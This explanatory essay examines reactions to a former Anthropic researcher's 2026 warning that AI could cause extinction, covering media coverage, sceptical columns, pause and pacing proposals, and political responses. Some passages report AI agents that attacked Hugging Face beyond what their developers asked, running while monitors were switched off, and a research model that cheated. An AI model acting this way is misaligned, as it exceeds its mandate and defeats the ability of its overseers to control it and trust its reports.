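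Coxon's leaving before his shares vested is stronger evidence of sincerity if a faker would have been unlikely to do the same. Suppose you initially think he is equally likely to be sincere or faking. If 20% of sincere people in his position would leave before their shares vested, and only 2% of fakers would, then his leaving raises the probability that he is sincere to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%. If 10% of fakers would leave early because they expected to gain something else, the probability is only 67%.

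Coxon did gain fame. Gizmodo noted that he would have more career choices than he had a week earlier, and he was thinking of becoming an independent commentator, a job in which a large audience helps. But he could hardly have counted on becoming famous, since earlier resignations had drawn far less attention, and few commentators earn as much as a researcher at a frontier lab. His fame weakens the evidence that he was sincere, though probably not by much.

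The signal would also be weaker if Coxon had spent only six weeks at Anthropic. He would then have had to stay about four and a half more months to get his first shares, which is a much bigger commitment. Coxon himself is the source for the four months he spent there, a figure that supports both his experience and his sacrifice.

Even a very strong signal of sincerity is weak evidence that a belief is true. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, was clearly sincere when he spent about $140,000 of his savings in 2011 on advertisements saying that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. The reason to listen to Coxon is his knowledge rather than what he gave up, since he had far better access to relevant evidence than Fitzpatrick did.

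Fear can also spread among colleagues without anyone pretending. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to *The contagion of fear*, a response to Coxon by the engineer Bryan Cantrill.

### The Wall Street Journal's exclusive

By paddo's account, the Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. Interviewing him and writing and editing the article would have taken much longer than that, so he must have decided to speak well before he posted. He had probably agreed an embargo, under which the newspaper would hold the story until a set time. ContentGrip calls the combination of posts and interview a "hybrid launch", in which Coxon published his own words while a national newspaper brought them wider attention.

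The exclusive mainly shows that Coxon planned the announcement rather than posting on impulse. Planning is not evidence of insincerity, because someone who believes that everyone's life is at risk would want as many people as possible to hear about it. Speaking to a reporter first also gives the reporter time to check basic facts, such as whether the person worked where they say they did.

### The report about a public relations firm

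On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics, made a more serious accusation in an announcement. It wrote that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisations, but that "familiar sources" said a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. It described DEY. as representing many of the most prominent people in AI safety. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the announcement to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

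One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, also said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that the interviews directly overlapped with Coxon going public.

The two allegations have different implications. Coxon could have denied on the first day that he was working with anyone, then accepted help a few days later, when dozens of producers wanted to speak to him. In that case his denial was true when he made it, though he should have corrected it. Booking Soares in advance, however, suggests that the firm knew what was coming. If Coxon had told the firm, his denial was at best misleading.

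There are more innocent explanations for the Soares interviews. His book came out in September 2025, so a publicist would have been arranging interviews around its first anniversary. The attack on Hugging Face had also created demand for people who could explain why AI might be dangerous. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to know when DEY. booked the interviews and what it told the broadcasters.

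The announcement named no sources, included no reply from Coxon or DEY, and didn't identify who was paying the firm. If Coxon was paying it to manage his diary, that would be fairly ordinary. If an advocacy group was paying, viewers had a good reason to want to know, because the group would have helped choose where they heard a supposedly independent witness. Pirate Wires was plainly hostile, referring to "safetyists" and to the "panic stirred up by Jacob". Its hostility is a reason to want documents, but hostile journalists can be right, and the allegation is specific enough to check.

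In the week of the thread, the newsletter Obsolete answered earlier conspiracy theories by arguing that no astroturf campaign (a paid effort posing as a spontaneous public movement) could get 100 million views in a day. If one could, it added, the AI industry would have a much better image. The newsletter cited attempts by the industry's side. Marketing agencies, for example, had offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about Chinese AI on behalf of Build American AI, a sister organisation of an industry-funded political group.

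This is a reasonable argument against the idea that someone bought Coxon's audience. It doesn't rebut Pirate Wires, since a firm can book a guest on television without having made the guest famous. But the thread was already popular before Coxon's main television appearances, so DEY. can't have made it popular by booking those appearances.

### What remains if the charges are true

If Coxon did spend only six weeks at Anthropic, his years at OpenAI would still support what he said about the speed of progress, but his description of Anthropic would depend on the current employees who confirmed it. He would also have misled Axios about his career, which would make his other unsupported statements harder to trust.

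A lie about DEY would do similar damage. It would matter most for claims that outsiders have to take on his word, such as how senior people talk in private. Axios's unnamed sources partly support his account of those conversations. His claim that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes would be weakened more, because few OpenAI staff replied to the thread.

Anyone who thinks that warnings of extinction are a way to sell shares should trust Coxon's colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks less than him. Anthropic gives its staff shares, so they presumably had more to gain from a higher valuation than he did. But Hubinger also said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and most companies would not want investors to read that before a listing.

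If all the charges were true, people could ignore Coxon, but Hubinger and others would still have said under their own names that they and their colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. Discrediting Coxon or proving him completely honest would barely change the case that AI could do so, because he had offered little evidence for it beyond the speed of progress and other people's fear.

Paddo went further and concluded that Coxon's disagreement with Dario Amodei was "never about the facts", because Amodei had said he mostly agreed with Coxon. That is too strong. Their dispute is partly about values, but they also disagree about whether researchers can learn to align a superintelligence in time.

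## Sceptical and satirical columns

Several columnists objected to the panic, whatever they thought of Coxon. They argued that it enriches the wrong people, distracts from harm AI already does, or lets people blame machines for human choices. Humour writers mostly made fun of companies that sell AI while saying they fear it.

### Who gains from the panic

Tenbarge began writing after a sceptical post brought her a flood of messages from anxious people, some of whom couldn't see why an industry would say it was working towards human extinction. She answered that companies can benefit from such warnings, while everyone else suffers from AI's pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) also treated the warnings as marketing.

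The best evidence for this is an advertisement that came out two months before the thread. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes an Anthropic commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI. A company doesn't usually pay to broadcast a message it expects to drive customers away. But Anthropic may have been promoting its carefulness more than its power, and advertising carefulness also reminds people of the danger.

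By contrast, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon could complicate Anthropic's share offering.

The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, compared Anthropic's behaviour to Taco Bell launching a burrito by describing what it will do to customers' intestines. It explained this behaviour as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company gains enough influence over regulators to turn the rules against its competitors. It argued that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI, so it encouraged a panic that made its product look powerful. The panic would lead to regulation, and Anthropic, known for safety, could then help write rules that shut out its rivals.

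The column's evidence is partly financial. It cites Parker Thayer, a researcher who found that the first three accounts to quote the thread belonged to officers of AI policy groups that shared a donor, Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was a co-creator of Skype and a leading investor in Anthropic. His grants included more than $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project since 2024 and $516,000 to Encode AI in 2025.

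But Tallinn helped found a centre for studying extinction risks at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before Anthropic was founded. Fear of these risks would explain the grants at least as well as a wish to protect his investment. Groups that campaign about AI risk are also the most likely to share such a thread first.

Regulatory capture is a reasonable worry. Anthropic could easily afford a rule that cost $10 million a year to follow, and a small developer might not survive it. But the theory doesn't fit Coxon's most drastic suggestion well, because a ban on improving models would have kept Anthropic in second place if it really was falling behind.

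The Daily Wire also points out that AI companies have no incentive to end humanity, since the people running them would die too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI executives want extinction, but Coxon fears an accident in the AI race. Lehman Brothers' executives had no incentive to bankrupt their firm, but they took the risks that destroyed it in 2008.

The column nevertheless calls misaligned AI the "core risk" and says the government should take the warnings seriously. It also complains that talk of literal apocalypse makes sensible controls harder to achieve.

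### Whether extinction is a distraction

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the press's obsession with doomsday a "misdirection" from a much deadlier problem, that the regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. Tenbarge's list of present harms supports a similar argument, that because attention is limited, journalists and politicians who focus mostly on extinction will neglect people AI is already hurting.

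Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

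The polls that Lichtenberg cited in Fortune are also hard to reconcile with a strong distraction effect. Opposition to data centres grew into a majority after years of public warnings about extinction, and people evidently still worried about their electricity bills.

Neither result fully answers Bode. Reading a few headlines in an experiment is very different from living through a week in which one resignation dominates television. The press and regulators could also neglect a problem the public still cares about. A newsroom that spends three days on Coxon has three fewer days to cover a polluting data centre, even if its readers would read about both.

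But Bode's point about regulators is also a reason to take Coxon seriously. If public agencies can't deal with pollution or fraud, they are unlikely to manage a superintelligence. People could want to repair those agencies whether they fear extinction or think the fear is silly.

### Whether hackers can reach critical infrastructure

The Daily Wire makes a more technical argument against Coxon's comparison with the attack on Hugging Face. It says that most critical infrastructure in the United States has an "air gap", meaning no physical connection to the internet, so hackers can't use a random flaw to kill millions of people. It accuses Coxon of leaving this out to frighten viewers.

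An electricity or water company typically has a business network, which staff use for email and billing, and a control network, which runs pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Security engineers advise keeping the two apart, but many companies link them so that managers can see live readings and suppliers can fix equipment remotely. A firewall usually protects the link by blocking unapproved traffic, but the networks are still connected.

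Attackers have reached utilities' control systems from outside. In December 2015 they entered the business networks of Ukrainian electricity companies through infected email attachments, stole passwords, and used them to log in to the control networks. They then opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual operation. Controllers of that type were reachable over the internet, and some still had the factory password, 1111.

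Hackers can sometimes disrupt infrastructure without reaching its controls. The Daily Wire concedes that they could hijack a utility's payroll system and says that something similar happened in 2021. It may mean the attack on Colonial Pipeline, in which criminals locked the company's business computers. The company itself shut down the pipeline as a precaution, cutting off the East Coast's largest supply of fuel for five days.

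The column is mostly right about nuclear power stations, its main example. American operators isolate the computers that matter most for safety, either with an air gap or with a device that lets data out but not in. Even an air gap can fail, though. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet. It probably got in on USB drives.

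So the claim is wrong about much of the country's infrastructure, and an AI system that could find new flaws quickly could probably do serious damage. The Daily Wire is still right that a hacked website is very far from extinction. Even a blackout across a continent, which could kill enormous numbers of people, would leave most of humanity alive. But even perfect air gaps would not protect against engineered diseases or an AI system that persuaded people to help it.

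### Whether people or machines would be to blame

In *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, a column for the Irish site TechCentral, MacInnes accepts that the danger might be real but objects to blaming AI for it. MacInnes starts by pointing out that OpenAI's chief scientist wants governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority, yet a couple of weeks before the column, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang joined a G20 technology ministers' meeting in North Carolina, where the US government promoted a "hands off" approach to regulation.

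MacInnes suggests that these aims are compatible, because governments could coordinate by agreeing to do very little. Either way, MacInnes adds, people will have made the decisions that led to disaster, so "don't blame AI".

The charge of inconsistency applies better to OpenAI than to Anthropic, since MacInnes doesn't say that anyone from Anthropic was at the meeting. His complaint against Anthropic is that it refused to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release.

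Coxon would presumably agree about the blame, since his thread accused two companies rather than AI itself. But a disaster can be people's fault without anyone having chosen it. People at OpenAI decided to run hacking tests with their best monitors switched off, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face, which their developers hadn't asked them to do. Establishing that OpenAI was responsible helps a court decide whom to hold liable, but engineers still need to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

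### Whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war

Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* criticised Coxon's statement that no other human activity is as dangerous. It pointed out that one side in an ongoing war has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and that people are still emitting greenhouse gases.

Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that allows a rough comparison between AI and nuclear war. Participants estimated the probability that each would cause human extinction by 2100, and the probability that each would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates, and "experts" are specialists in the risk in question.

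| Outcome by 2100 | Who answered | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.07% |
| Extinction | Experts | 3% | 0.55% |
| A tenth of humanity killed | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 4% |
| A tenth of humanity killed | Experts | 12% | 8% |

Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Coxon's ranking is therefore fairly defensible if "danger" means extinction, and much more doubtful if it includes anything that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

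The comparison also depends on the period. A nuclear war could start tomorrow, whereas superintelligence has yet to be built. A forecast that runs to 2100 allows decades for the risk from AI to catch up with the risk from nuclear war, but Coxon was talking about the next few years. Climate change is already causing harm, but hardly anyone expects it to cause extinction by 2030.

Coxon was more cautious in a Fox interview that The Daily Wire quoted, calling AI "possibly the most dangerous technology that humanity has ever created". Gizmodo would have had little to object to in that statement, since it includes the word "possibly".

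### Doomsday predictions that failed

In *Will AI kill us all?*, the British comedian and columnist Andrew Doyle (2026) is surprised that so few people had already heard how worried AI experts were. He understands why readers might dismiss the warning as doom-mongering, and mentions Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026. But he argues that Coxon and Hubinger are different because they have worked directly on frontier models.

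He also rejects the comparison with the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines that threatened their wages. Coxon had been paid to build the AI he was warning about, so he was speaking against his own trade.

The Daily Wire uses failed predictions to reach a more sceptical conclusion. One of its examples is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years. AI did become very good at reading scans, but there are now more radiologists than ever. Hinton has since explained that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he hadn't understood how much else radiologists do.

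This mistake should reduce confidence in Hinton's forecasts of AI's effects on the world more than in his forecasts of its capabilities. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on both kinds of forecast.

### The jokes

The Babylon Bee, a conservative Christian satire site, published several pieces about the warning. Its *Anthropic Boasts They Will Kill Off Humanity Way Before OpenAI* (2026) imagines a press conference where executives show that Claude can bring down civilisation with about half the computing power ChatGPT needs. In the piece, Anthropic's commitment to safety means the extinction will be extremely polite.

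The joke is that AI companies treat the end of the world as another benchmark to win. It exaggerates something real, since labs do measure how well their models can hack, and Anthropic does compete on its reputation for safety. But labs run such tests partly to decide what safeguards they need, much as carmakers run crash tests to make cars safer.

The Babylon Bee's *Oh, Your Intelligent Creations Are Trying To Kill You?* (2026) came out the day after the thread. In it, a chief executive warns his staff that AI is becoming hostile, then hears Jesus, who finds it interesting that someone would make intelligent creatures, give them good rules and watch them rebel. When a church tells the executive to stop, he refuses to let China destroy the world, saying, "No one kills off humanity except for us!"

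The last line is a fair criticism of the race argument if superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it. But it doesn't apply to people who think, as Anthropic's leaders say they do, that a careful developer could build it safely.

In November, The Babylon Bee's *Anthropic Offers Public Amazing Opportunity To Invest In The Apocalypse* (2026) portrayed the company celebrating its stock-market debut by letting ordinary Americans buy a piece of the end of the world. Buying shares in a company that might end the world is less contradictory than it looks. Suppose a $100 share will be worth $200 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, and the buyer puts the chance of extinction at 10%. The share's expected value is then $180, and keeping the $100 in cash wouldn't help the buyer if everyone died.

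Someone could therefore believe Hubinger and still buy shares, so a high share price is little evidence that investors think the danger is imaginary. The stock market also can't be relied on to restrain a company that might kill everyone, since people who own no shares bear most of the risk.

The newsletter Counterpoint (2026), in *“AI Armageddon” Edition*, asked ChatGPT to satirise itself and added editors' comments in bold. ChatGPT compared AI companies that ask for regulation to Dr Frankenstein running into the village square to announce that his creature is alive and ask whether anyone knows how to kill it. The joke makes the request for rules look sensible but far too late. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the system Coxon fears most doesn't exist yet. Companies that ask for help before they finish building it would deserve some credit, though the public might still wonder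 why they are continuing.

The comedian Bill Maher started from the same contradiction but shared the alarm. In April, five months before the thread, he told his television audience that if the people making AI were scared of it, "it's time to shut the whole thing down" until someone understood what was going on, according to Hollywood Entertainment News' *Bill Maher Takes Bold Stance on AI With Dire Warning*.

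### What ridicule can establish

Satire is good at exposing a mismatch between what people say and what they do. If a doctor smokes while telling patients that smoking kills, the patients may reasonably doubt the doctor's willpower, but they would be foolish to conclude that cigarettes are safe.

Laughing at the contradiction also doesn't show whether a company should stop warning people or stop building. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* calls for an end to building in its title, and adds that AI could cause many other catastrophes whether or not it causes extinction.

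Coxon replied that his former colleagues are more trapped than hypocritical. In a television interview transcribed in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he said they were "completely genuine" when they begged to be regulated, and would love an international body to let them proceed at a reasonable pace. That may be true of many researchers, but it is a weaker defence of executives, who can decide what their companies lobby for.

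In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) writes that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulatory capture, and that he understands why most of the public had dismissed extinction as a fantasy. He still thinks the warnings deserve serious attention. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which gives readers a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

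Axios gives a more specific reason to listen to the warnings. Labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later ones months in advance, so they are often warning about progress that nobody outside can see. This also makes the warnings harder to check. A columnist who suspects exaggeration cannot tell from a press release, but an outside evaluator with access to the unreleased models could.

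## What Coxon asked for and what companies and politicians did

Coxon's only direct request was that researchers at the labs "call for different conditions". He also implied in the thread that American labs should agree on how fast to proceed, that a public body rather than a private company should decide whether to launch self-improving AI, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

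### Whether Coxon said what to do

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question: what people are supposed to do about the danger. Forlini pointed out that Coxon suggested no legislation and named no project to shut down. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz similarly accused Coxon of "vagueposting".

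Forlini is right that Coxon proposed no bill and gave the public nothing to do. Only labs could join a pacing agreement between labs, and Coxon didn't suggest that readers write to a legislator or support a campaign. But he had a partial answer for companies and governments. A ban on improving capabilities would stop every frontier project, so he hardly needed to list them. He could still have made the idea more concrete in his interviews by naming one, such as the large training run OpenAI had begun on 28 August.

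Coxon probably had little to say to the public because he was writing mainly for his former colleagues. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he said he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response". He had given a newspaper interview beforehand, so he must have expected some attention from outside the labs, but far less than he got.

Coxon was a little more specific in interviews. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by restricting recursive self-improvement, and he told ABC that he wanted "some sort of slowdown between the people building the different AIs". He still didn't explain who would write the rules or what a voter should ask for.

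### Pauses, pacing and permanent bans

Coxon asked for a temporary ban, which would be a pause. Dario Amodei wants pacing, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants both a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. These proposals forbid different things, so someone could support one and oppose the others.

| | Pause | Pacing | Permanent ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Improving capabilities at all | Improving them faster than safety checks allow | Building superintelligence, however slowly |
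| How long it lasts | Until a set date or condition | As long as the rules apply, while work continues | Indefinitely |
| Who decides | Governments, or all the leading companies together | One company, a group of companies or a government | Governments, and eventually a treaty |
| How to check it | Inspect data centres for forbidden training | Put evaluators inside each company | Test for warning signs before anyone finishes building it |

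A pause sounds like the easiest of these to check, but some ways of improving a model may be harder to detect than others. Pretraining a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months, so an inspector with access to the data centre could probably spot it. Reinforcement learning can use far less computing power. Labs can also improve the software around a model without retraining it, for example to help a thousand copies of an existing agent cooperate better. Coxon's phrase "improving model capabilities" clearly covers reinforcement learning, but it's hard to say whether it covers these software changes.

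Ending a pause could also be dangerous. Suppose labs keep buying chips during a two-year pause and double their computing power each year. The first training run afterwards could use four times as much computing power as the last one before the pause, so capabilities might jump when people had less recent experience with new models. Limiting chips too could avoid this, but would make a pause more expensive and harder to agree on.

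Pacing allows smaller steps that researchers can learn from. But a company can call almost any schedule "paced", so the term means little unless someone specifies how long the delay is and what has to happen during it.

A permanent ban on superintelligence has to forbid its precursors, because nobody can safely wait until a superintelligence exists to test whether it breaks the law. If legislators choose those precursors badly, they will either ban ordinary products or miss the dangerous ones.

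### What the companies said first

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. According to paddo, Anthropic then told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Anthropic's statement didn't really address Coxon's objection, which was to the race itself.

Amodei answered much more fully on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him calling the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

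The CNN remark was plainly about Coxon, but it's less clear that the thread caused the essay. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had also signed the July open letter on pacing. The thread may have affected when he published and how strongly he wrote, but he was already moving in this direction.

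By that night, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and xAI (Elon Musk) had all publicly backed him, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did too. Paddo describes this as a coordinated launch, which would suggest that some preparation came before the thread. Musk's support would have been surprising a few months earlier. According to NDTV, he had called Anthropic's Claude "evil" before announcing in July that he had been wrong about the company.

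Jensen Huang of Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier. His company sells the chips that labs use to train models, so he had a reason to dislike a slowdown. The other executives' position also served their interests, because each could support a joint slowdown without giving up anything until the others did.

### Amodei's September plan

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

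1. Each frontier company takes in outside evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that anyone complies.

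Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. This could matter a lot, because a model can learn bad behavior long before its release tests. For example, an evaluator who saw only the final version of OpenAI's research model would have had to guess why it cheated.

The second step is legally awkward because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which can let them overcharge customers. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support. So the agreement between American labs that Coxon was optimistic about may depend on politicians as well as on trust between companies.

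Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, a company could keep training more capable models as long as it took enough time to make them safe and outsiders confirmed this. He didn't say in the three steps how much time would be enough.

### The November plan

Amodei was more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

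Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

The 14-day wait would slow research by less than 14 days, because staff can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the lab would spend 14 days on work that would have taken about 9 days with the new model, so it would lose about 5 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 30 days. If the new model would make research three times as fast, the lab would lose about 9 days with the 14-day wait and 60 days with the 90-day wait.

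So the rule slows a lab more when the new model is a bigger improvement, which is when people most need time to study it. But 14 days is a very short delay. The six-week delay to pretraining probably matters more for now, though it is less than an eighth of the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, after falling the week before. This is some evidence that shareholders wouldn't punish a company for slowing down. It is weak evidence about a longer delay, because investors may have expected six weeks to cost Anthropic almost nothing.

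### How Amodei's proposals compare with Coxon's

| Issue | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between American labs | More feasible since the Hugging Face attack | Common standards and speed limits, with government help |
| Recursive self-improvement | Labs could restrict it first | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and 14 days at Anthropic now |
| Stopping all improvement for a time | May be necessary to prevent a global race | "Infeasible and undesirable" |
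| Who decides | Not a private company | Anthropic for its own first steps, then a law for everyone |
| Other countries | The world is not on track to prevent a race | Safety talks with China, while keeping export controls |
| Before training a superintelligence | Rigorously understand its mind | Assess its risks, and let the government block risky training |

Paddo argued on 13 September, before Anthropic had delayed anything, that Coxon and Amodei agreed only about the problem, and that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". But Coxon told ABC News that day that Amodei's plan was "great" and "a substantial step towards what I was talking about". They also agreed on part of the solution, since both wanted American companies to slow down together.

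Amodei and Coxon still disagree sharply about a pause. Amodei thinks that stopping would let authoritarian countries build powerful AI first and would deny people its benefits. Coxon thought the same international race might make a temporary ban necessary. A ban that covered China would remove much of Amodei's first objection, while one that covered only American companies would strengthen it. Coxon didn't say which he meant, but only a ban that included China could prevent a global race.

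The two men came closer to agreeing on who should decide. In September, Amodei had Anthropic set its own pace and invited others to check. Karpf objected that a company shouldn't police itself while it prepares to tell investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion. In November, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government overrule companies, including his own. If Congress passed it, the final decision on whether to start a dangerous training run would no longer be made in a private company's Slack.

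Amodei's plan is furthest from meeting the request in Coxon's last post, which was for a rigorous understanding of AI models. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran its tests even if no one has that understanding. A 90-day wait would also be too short if it takes ten years to develop.

### What American politicians did

The next day, Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, the Associated Press reported. He was already drafting the bill, according to paddo. The thread gave him a good moment to announce it, and perhaps a larger audience.

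Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). Critics think the list of precursors would cover existing systems, as that headline suggests.

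The bill includes some of what Forlini found missing from the thread, such as a public body to make decisions. It also goes much further than Coxon, who suggested only a temporary ban. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Coxon had described a similar first step to WIRED, but as an agreement between two companies.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the thread "scary as hell", according to paddo. His reaction was surprising because Cruz, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for technology, had tried in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The comment didn't commit him to supporting any particular rule.

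Other politicians' statements are linked to Coxon's warning mostly by their timing. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the Democrats in the House of Representatives, urged lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI on the day of Coxon's ABC interview. By then Amodei's essay was also in the news. The United Nations' human rights chief, Volker Türk, demanded "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety in the same week as the thread, but the Associated Press presented this as part of a wider call for caution rather than a reply to Coxon.

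On 14 September President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, Associated Press, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters, November 2026).

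Trump's tone had clearly changed, but his policy had changed less. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026). Only the timing links any of this to the thread, and Amodei's campaign, the summer's hacks and talks with China are at least equally plausible causes.

Those talks bear on the part of the problem Coxon was gloomiest about. By mid-September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Governments plan state visits long in advance, so the thread can't have caused the meeting, though public alarm may have made AI more prominent in it. Amodei notes that the White House afterwards took steps towards a hotline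 with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). His charge is more plausible for the plan's audits and evaluators, which small developers would find harder to afford, than for its waiting period. A wait before using a much stronger model mainly slows the company with the strongest model, so a company trying to protect its lead would have little reason to suggest one unless it expected to be exempt or thought the rule would never pass.

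### Whether public opinion moved

In a poll published a month after the thread, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC, October 2026). The majority included both Democrats and Republicans. The poll is weak evidence that Coxon changed public opinion, because Americans were already wary. When the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll of voters in July 2023, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

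Polls about survival seem to show the opposite. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, Our World in Data, November 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% said AI could threaten the future of civilisation.

Neither comparison can show what effect the thread had. The pollsters asked different questions, one pair of polls surveyed voters in one and all adults in the other, and more than three years passed between them. Wanting to slow AI down also differs from thinking it is moving too fast, because someone can dislike the speed and still oppose intervening.

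A good test would be to ask similar samples the same question in August and October 2026. With 1,000 people in each poll, a result near 64% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two such results has a margin of about 4, so a rise from 61% to 64% could be chance. A larger rise could still have come from the hacks or Amodei's essay, unless people who had heard of Coxon changed their minds more than people who hadn't.

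The thread may have made people think about AI more often without changing their opinion of it as much. Forlini mentions that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and that the warning was the first AI story to reach a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology. Someone could have told a pollster in 2023 that AI was dangerous and then not thought about it for three years. Politicians have much more reason to act on an opinion when voters are talking about it.

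### What had changed by December 2026

Congress has not passed the Sanders–Casar bill or a law based on Amodei's outline. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban (*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Newsweek, December 2026).

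The main laws on frontier AI predated the thread, and none of them stops a company from training a more capable model. California had required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits from 2028.

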